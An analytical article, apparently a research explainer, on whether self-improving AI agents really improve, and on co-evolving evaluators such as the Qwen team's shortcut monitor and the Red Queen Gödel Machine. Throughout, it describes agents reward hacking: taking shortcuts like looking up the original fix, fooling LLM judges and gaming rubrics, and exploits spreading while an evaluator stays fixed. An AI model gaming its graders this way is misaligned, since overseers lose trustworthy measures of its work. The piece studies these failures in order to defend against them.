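1. **Try both versions on new tasks of the same kind**, preferably tasks newer than either model's training data. If most of the gain survives, memorised answers can't explain it, and the evaluators can go straight to the third check.
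2. **If the gain disappears, look for memorised answers.** Contamination is the likely cause if the new version recites solutions or follows rules that the evaluators have removed. If it does neither, overfitting to the old tasks is more likely. It is also more likely if only the code around the model changed, because both versions then have the same memories.
3. **Try a different benchmark of the same skill**, one on which scores can still rise. If the gain appears only on tasks like the original ones, the agent has improved narrowly. That may be enough for a team that needs only that kind of work.
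4. **Have people judge the work without knowing which version produced it.** If they accept more of the new version's work, the gain is real in the sense that matters to users. If they don't, the agent has become better at passing tests but no more useful.

Testing only the new version of a model on altered tasks can leave it unclear whether the model improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original DeepSWE tasks, about 15 points more than Cognition measured for Kimi K3 with a different harness. On MaxxBench's altered versions of those tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 68.0%, almost exactly K3's score on the originals. The whole improvement is probably real if K3 would also lose about 16 points on the altered tasks, but it doesn't extend beyond the original tasks if K3 would lose nothing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* didn't run K3 on MaxxBench, so its results fit either conclusion.

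## Does it help to let the evaluator change with the agent?

Developers can also update the evaluator while the agent improves. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), argues that they have to, because "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". (The *policy* is the model in training.)

The team thinks a good grader must be cheap enough to run at scale, faithful to people's intent and hard to game, and that most existing graders meet only two of these requirements. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover little of what a user wants. LLM judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger model learns to fool them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but they can't grade millions of attempts.

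To test a changing evaluator, the team trained a coding model with a monitor that searched each trajectory for known shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix, and penalised them. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read new trajectories and added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. Averaged over three SWE-bench variants, the share of runs that passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell by about eight points because the rise in passes without shortcuts offset most, but not all, of the drop in passes with them.

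The team used the same monitor to train and evaluate the model, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list counted as honest work. They compared the updated monitor with no monitor at all, so the experiment doesn't show that the updates were necessary. A monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well.

The general claim is too strong. Lean is a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof, and barring a bug, the checker stays just as reliable when the provers get better. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. But a grader doesn't have to decide every case, and the theorem applies to weak agents as much as to strong ones.

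### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agent versions that rewrite their own code. Each version contains evaluators as well as agents that do the task. In the paper-writing experiment, a version consists of a writer, a reviewer and a *meta-agent* that can edit the code of all three.

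Iacob and colleagues describe a search that works as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for each role that needs one. Until the next checkpoint, this evaluator grades the work of every version.
2. Between checkpoints, the system creates new versions and tests existing ones. It prefers to build on versions whose descendants have scored well.
3. At a checkpoint, it compares the current evaluator with challengers from the archive. It scores them all on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of items with trusted labels, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
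4. A challenger takes over only if it has a higher anchor score. A tie keeps the current evaluator.
5. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the rankings. It keeps scores from other sources, such as software tests.

The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of an evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator has judged $S$ anchor items correctly and $F$ incorrectly, the system represents its accuracy by the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$ and takes the 5th percentile as the score. A challenger with 9 correct answers out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it does not replace a current evaluator with 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

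Deleting the old scores keeps the search from comparing versions that were judged by different standards. Suppose version A passed 90 of 100 evaluations by a lenient reviewer, but a new, stricter reviewer would pass only 40% of its work. Version B later passes 60% under the strict reviewer. If the system keeps the old scores, A still averages 65% after 100 more evaluations by the strict reviewer, so the search ranks it above B even though B is better.

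When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the rankings before and after they replaced the evaluator had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly affected the search. When they deleted the old scores, the rankings changed permanently. This shows that a new evaluator can affect the search, but not that it improves it. The control run's reviewer scored 92.9% on the anchor and the full system's reviewer scored 95.0%, each with a margin of error of about ten points.

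Deletion also costs money, because the system has to test old versions again. To limit this, the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With this spacing, the number of records the system has to reprocess is at most twice the total number of evaluations.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a bound on how much accuracy a replacement can lose. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that no candidate's estimated score is off by more than $\eta$. Then

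$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta.$$

In the worst case, the system overrates the winner by $\eta$ and underrates the old evaluator by $\eta$. If each estimate is within 3 points of the true accuracy, a replacement lowers accuracy on the anchor by at most 6 points. With exact scores, $\eta$ is zero and every replacement improves accuracy on the anchor. The bound does not cover accuracy on work unlike that in the anchor, which a changing agent may well produce.

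### Did the agents improve?

The table compares the best agents from the Red Queen Gödel Machine with those from a similar search whose evaluator stayed fixed.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator | Held-out sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort | Tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot | Tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Writing papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers per writer |
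| Writing proofs | Average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems |

On DeepSWE, the new coder solved 23 of 28 tasks and the other solved 21, a gap of 7 points with a standard error of about 11. Even if the new coder solved everything the other one did plus two more tasks, two equally good coders would produce that split in its favor a quarter of the time. It also led by two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort, but these runs used the same 28 tasks, so they add little evidence. The Polyglot lead is three tasks out of 166. Neither result shows that a changing evaluator produces better coders. The fixed-evaluator search's gain of six points over a standard scaffold, on the same 28 DeepSWE tasks, is just as uncertain.

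The reviewers' records on DeepSWE give another reason for doubt. The benchmark's tests still graded the coder, and the reviewer only added a second opinion. All the reviewers before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no information. The search had created the winning coder before the last reviewer took over.

Choosing reviewers by their anchor scores did eventually produce one that could tell good patches from bad. On patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, that last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, compared with 89%.

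The gain in paper acceptance is far too large to be sampling error. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but excluding that reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. Even the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 86% of the new writer's papers, compared with 64% of the papers from its own system.

Whether the papers improved is much less clear. The writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, so they may share the same biases. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%. No person reviewed the papers, and the writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. The experiment is good evidence that the writers got better at convincing GPT-5.5 reviewers, including those from other systems, but weak evidence that they got better at science.

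Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. In the fixed-evaluator search, the reviewer accepted these papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. These papers counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the human-labelled anchor counted for the rest.

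The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on 100 held-out human papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The original reviewers had accepted half of those papers, which implies that the new reviewer rejected about 19 of the 50 they accepted and let through about one of the 50 they rejected. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody measured.

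In the proof experiment, the new prover averaged 4.33 marks and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07, but the pipeline earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of its gradings compared with 48.3%. The standard errors were about 0.4 marks, which is larger than the gap between the averages. The true uncertainty is larger still, because these errors treat three graders' marks for one proof as independent. Without the marks from the Red Queen Gödel Machine's own grader, the new prover's average falls to 4.03, about the same as the pipeline's 4.08.

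The best evidence for changing the evaluator comes from a control run with a fixed reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its scores had saturated and could not show further improvement. It was right about only 78% of the anchor papers, while the runs that allowed replacements found reviewers that were right about more than 90%. Replacing the reviewer made further improvement measurable again. It is still unknown whether this would lead to better agents in longer searches, and the University of Cambridge describes the work as preliminary.

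### Keeping the grader and changing the tasks

Where a trustworthy checker exists, developers can keep it fixed and make the tasks harder. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write proofs in Lean. The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and working methods, but a protected program used Lean to recheck every proof.

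The benchmark always held 76 problems from three levels, ranging from one-step lemmas to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. If the best agent solved more than 30% of the benchmark, the system retired up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. Each replacement came from the next level if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level, and from the same level otherwise. New problems counted as unsolved, which lowered the agent's measured mastery and kept the benchmark from becoming too hard too quickly.

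The best agent tested from this run solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems. The best from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%, and the starting agent solved 12.7%. The 13-point gap between the two runs is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of problems.

The lead of the run with changing tasks could still be luck, because Li and colleagues ran each kind of search only once. They also tested nine agents from that run and only two from the other. By generation 2, when the system could have replaced at most 12 of the 76 tasks, the run with changing tasks already had an agent that solved 38.9% of the held-out problems. Much of its lead may therefore come from a good early rewrite, with little help from the harder problems. The system also had only 365 problems to draw from, so this method postpones saturation but doesn't prevent it.

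### A metric that starts from ten examples

Many tasks have neither tests nor a proof checker. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a metric for such tasks out of small detectors, each looking for one kind of defect. The search favours metrics that agree with ten trusted reference items and with the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. A separate anchor, which the search does not use, is then used to audit the metric. The audit is necessary because ten items are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a metric is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on ten items has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

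Agents improved against this metric as it evolved. On code generation, database queries and report writing, their held-out gains were 88–110% of those from the same process using correct answers or the best available rubric. This suggests that developers can build a usable metric with almost no labelled data. It doesn't show that a changing metric is better than a good fixed one, since the good fixed one was the standard for comparison. Without the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric became a "vacuous detector".

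### The anchor is still a fixed test

A fixed anchor can fail in the same ways as any other fixed test. Iacob and colleagues admit that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions it already contains. For instance, a reviewer selected for matching past accept-or-reject decisions gets no credit for noticing a flaw that the original reviewers usually missed.

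In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues propose adding other objectives, such as rejecting the AI-written papers that fooled an earlier reviewer, and using the anchor only as a guardrail. This can take an evaluator beyond the anchor, but someone has to choose the extra objectives, and there are no trusted labels for checking that choice.

The system can also select an evaluator that scored well by luck. It hides the selection results from the meta-agent, which makes deliberate overfitting harder. Its cautious score corrects for a challenger having few results, but not for picking the best of many challengers on the same hundred or so items.

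A measure of evaluator quality can also be exploited. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) examined a measure that averages how relevant each criterion in a grading rubric is to the task. Merging several criteria into one made the rubric worse but raised its score, because a broader criterion is relevant to more of the task. A search that selected rubrics by this measure would gradually fill them with vague, compound criteria.

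Agents also have plenty of time to exploit each evaluator. The main runs on Polyglot, papers and proofs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, and their last checkpoints came after 4,096 and 8,192. Each late evaluator so stayed in place for about 4,000 evaluations, long enough for an exploit to spread through the archive. The exploit then survives unless the next evaluator happens to reject it. The anchor may not help, because it consists of older work by other people or models, which might not contain the exploit.

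Having no anchor would be worse, since developers often can't tell in advance whether a change will improve an evaluator. The Qwen team repeatedly revised its instructions for an agent that grades whole software projects. With the fourth version, the agent picked the best of several projects 67.4% of the time. With the fifth, which had more detailed rules, it did so only 59.6% of the time.

### Comparing scores over time

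When the evaluator changes, a falling score no longer necessarily means that the agent got worse. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators that at first received only the beginning and end of long reports, in one case about 6% of the text. Once they received the full text, the score for the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Comparing new reports scored by the corrected evaluator with the old 0.92 would have made the agent look worse even if its reports were just as good.

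Developers can avoid this by keeping some old work and grading it again with each new evaluator. Li and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, rerunning only the best agent whenever the benchmark changed. If that agent scored 40% on the old tasks and 32% on the new ones, the system multiplied all later scores by $0.40/0.32=1.25$. These factors compound, and by generation 15 the combined factor was 3.17.

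Each factor depends on a single agent's score on 76 problems, where a score of 40% has a standard error of more than 5 points. The adjusted scores also guided the search only loosely towards general ability. One of the agents that the researchers picked for the final test, from generation 9, solved only 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent.

Iacob et al. and Li et al. both used tests outside the search to show that their agents had improved. A changing evaluator can guide a search, but its scores can't show how much the agent has improved.

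### Drifting together

The worst outcome would be for the agent and evaluator to agree increasingly with each other but less with people. The easiest way to cause this is to choose evaluators by the scores they give. For this reason, *DecoEvo*, which evolves an agent's instructions together with a grading rubric, uses separate objectives for the two. If the agent's score helped to select the rubric, the search could appear to make progress by making the rubric easier. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this problem because giving high marks doesn't improve an evaluator's chance of being selected.

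Updating an evaluator from overall results can also damage it. Suppose one part of a verifier checks an answer's citations, and developers retrain that part on whether the whole answer was right. As the agent improves, more of its answers are right despite bad citations, so the retraining teaches the citation checker to accept bad citations. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) tested this kind of update in four settings, and in all four the update lowered a standard measure of the retrained part's accuracy by at least 0.05. Training the part on labels for its own task, such as a person's verdict on the citations, avoids the problem but costs more.

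Even a well-anchored evaluator can become biased toward the agents it evolved with. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's grader gave full marks to 12 of the 20 proofs by the prover that evolved alongside it, while the two other graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the hand-designed pipeline's proofs. The difference is only a few proofs, and the co-evolved grader agreed with human marks at least as well as the others, so it may have been right. But the agents and evaluators in this system run on the same model and share much of their code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared code or both roles, so a single edit could easily give both the same blind spot.

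Zhang and colleagues rely on a judge outside the loop. In their report-writing experiment, the agents learned to game the rubric, and an independent judge detected this. The researchers fixed the problem with one detector, and a judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner. Using an independent judge works only if developers don't keep adding detectors until that judge stops finding problems.
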